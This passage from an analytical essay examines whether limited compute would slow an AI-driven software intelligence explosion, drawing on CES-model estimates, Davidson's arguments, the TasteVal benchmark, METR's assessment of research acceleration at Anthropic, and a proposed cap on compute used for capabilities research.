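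There are good reasons to distrust both numbers. If the first model were right, accounting for the size of training runs would not have changed the estimate, but it fell from 2.58 to −0.10. The first estimate also depends on the method and data used. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, slightly below the critical value of one, and using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67.

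The second estimate depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, which Whitfill and Wu did not have. Based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, they assumed that every company used one third as much compute for research as for training in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is proportional to this ratio, so it never changes in their data. They warn that this makes the estimate potentially unreliable and that it "could be badly wrong". With only 27 observations, better data could easily change both results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now includes how the company allocates its compute, the kind of figure the estimates lacked.

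### The argument that compute limits research only late

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, argues that a limit probably exists but takes effect late. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, uses the same kind of formula with a parameter $\rho = (\sigma - 1)/\sigma$. If compute stays fixed at its present level, $\rho$ is negative and compute has the weight $\alpha$, then unlimited labor can speed up software progress by a factor of at most

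$$\alpha^{1/\rho}.$$

With equal weights for labor and compute, the formula gives these speeds relative to today's:

| Research labor, relative to today | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = -0.2$ | $\rho = -0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 5.7 |

The last column corresponds to a published estimate for American manufacturing, which the research group Epoch AI had used to argue that limited compute would stop an explosion early. Davidson considers values between −0.2 and 0 most likely for AI research and concludes that limited compute would make little difference in the early stages. The table supports this for ten times the labor. But at 1,000 times the labor, the speed is only 10 at −0.2 and 32 at 0, so compute may start to limit progress sooner than the note suggests.

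Some of Davidson's reasons concern the data. In the economic studies, the ratio of labor to capital typically varied by a factor of about two, so applying the formula to a thousandfold increase in labor means extrapolating far beyond that range. The studies also measured the effect of more workers, whereas AI researchers may become smarter and faster as well as more numerous.

His other reasons concern testing. Researchers with plenty of time to think can design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop them early. They can also improve AI without training a model, for example by rewriting the harness, as in *Skill∞*. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

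The best reply to the last point is that more efficient algorithms don't increase the number of experiments *near the frontier*, because the largest models use them too. Davidson answers that over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell considerably, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

The weight $\alpha$ deserves as much attention as $\rho$. It is the percentage by which one percent more compute would speed up research today, and nobody has measured it well. At $\rho = -0.2$, the maximum research speed is over 3,000 times today's if $\alpha$ is 0.2, 32 times if it is 0.5, and about 3 times if it is 0.8. A laboratory with abundant chips and few good researchers would have a low $\alpha$, so it could gain a great deal from artificial researchers before compute limited further gains.

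Davidson is uncertain, giving a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite the limits on compute, software progress alone could achieve in under a year what would otherwise take 100,000 times as much training compute.

### Whether small experiments are informative

Davidson's answer about near-frontier experiments assumes that people have measured algorithmic progress correctly. But many new training methods are scale-dependent, meaning they help little in small models and much more in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of $10^{20}$ operations and four times as efficient in a run of $10^{25}$.

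A laboratory that tested this method only at the small scale could easily discard it, because random variation between runs might hide a 10 percent gain. Here the small-scale test is biased against methods that need scale. A laboratory can correct for this by testing each method at several sizes and extrapolating the trend, but that takes more runs, and the largest runs use most of the compute.

If laboratories discover a method in small models and then multiply their training compute, the method's benefit grows, and part of the apparent historical progress in algorithms came from additional hardware. Progress during a software explosion would lack this contribution from hardware.

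Davidson thinks the resulting error is small if companies measure progress about once a year or more often. Suppose a company trains a model with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 2026, and its 2025 methods would have needed $10^{26}$ to match it. The new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. The company should instead compare the methods at its 2025 scale. If the new methods used $10^{25}$ operations, the old ones might need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ to match them, a factor of 2.5. With these invented numbers, the correction lowers the estimated rate of progress by about a quarter. A company could make it with one extra run at the old scale, and Davidson asks AI companies to publish such figures.

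According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but it is unclear whether experiments do need more.

### TasteVal: fewer GPU-hours for the same result

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) directly tests whether better thinking can save compute. It gives AI models and human experts eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Participants only design experiments and interpret the results. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the experiments for all of them on a single H100. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time.

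The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is two. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared models with the best expert attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the compute used, has doubled much more slowly, about every 14.6 months.

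A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. At most $100 of the $282 went to GPU time, so designing, coding and monitoring the experiments cost more than running them. A multiplier of 2.3 cuts 40 GPU-hours to about 17, which saves $57. That saving alone would hardly justify a more expensive researcher, but if each experiment needed 1,000 chips instead of one, the same multiplier would save $57,000.

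Jaffe and Sherburn also made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments. It had to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. The total cost rose by 53 percent, and the model became 1.38 times as efficient with compute, although the confidence interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no effect. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this kind of substitution of thinking for compute. In this setup the extra thinking cost more than the GPU time it could save, but with larger experiments it would cost less.

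The researchers also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate the trend and expect models to close 90 percent of the gap by late 2030. Predictions this accurate could remove some bad candidates before testing, as SIFT's judge does for agents.

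The models were worse than the best experts at handling noise. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it saved compute partly by skipping the repetitions that protect against the winner's curse.

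TasteVal shows that AI can get more out of small experiments, but it does not show that small experiments are enough. The conditions were favorable, because scoring was quick and precise and every experiment fitted on one chip. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. None of the submissions they classified contained a component new to the research literature. The multiplier also measures time on a single chip, and a laboratory that runs thousands of experiments in parallel learns less from each new result before it starts the next.

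### The acceleration at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, the evaluation organization METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

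Training compute is not the same as compute for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the latter explains a large part of the speedup. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their additional ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

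$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labor}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}.$$

Under this formula, doubling the pace takes 3.5 times as much labor if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute doubles too. In the second case, labor accounts for 55 percent of the acceleration. Multiplying that by METR's 80 percent gives AI a 44 percent share, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half. The argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do rather than on published figures for its research compute. One could also credit AI with part of the compute's effect, since the extra chips were worth using only because AI supplied more ideas to test.

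Kaplan's post is consistent with this. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and also that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, because algorithms that took many experiments to find can make the final training run fairly small. We can therefore infer little from the size of that run about the resources used for selection.

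The formula can also be used to estimate the effect of limiting experiments. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of compute that AI companies may use for research on capabilities, and roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example of a company's accounts, that share is 64 percent. Under Greenblatt's formula, cutting it to 15 percent with labor unchanged would slow software progress by 48 percent. The reduction would be about 40 percent with the same weights and Whitfill and Wu's substitution estimate of 2.58, and 77 percent if labor could not replace compute at all. How easily labor can replace compute is disputed, but the answer affects a laboratory's loss from running only a quarter as many tests much less than its gain from unlimited artificial researchers.
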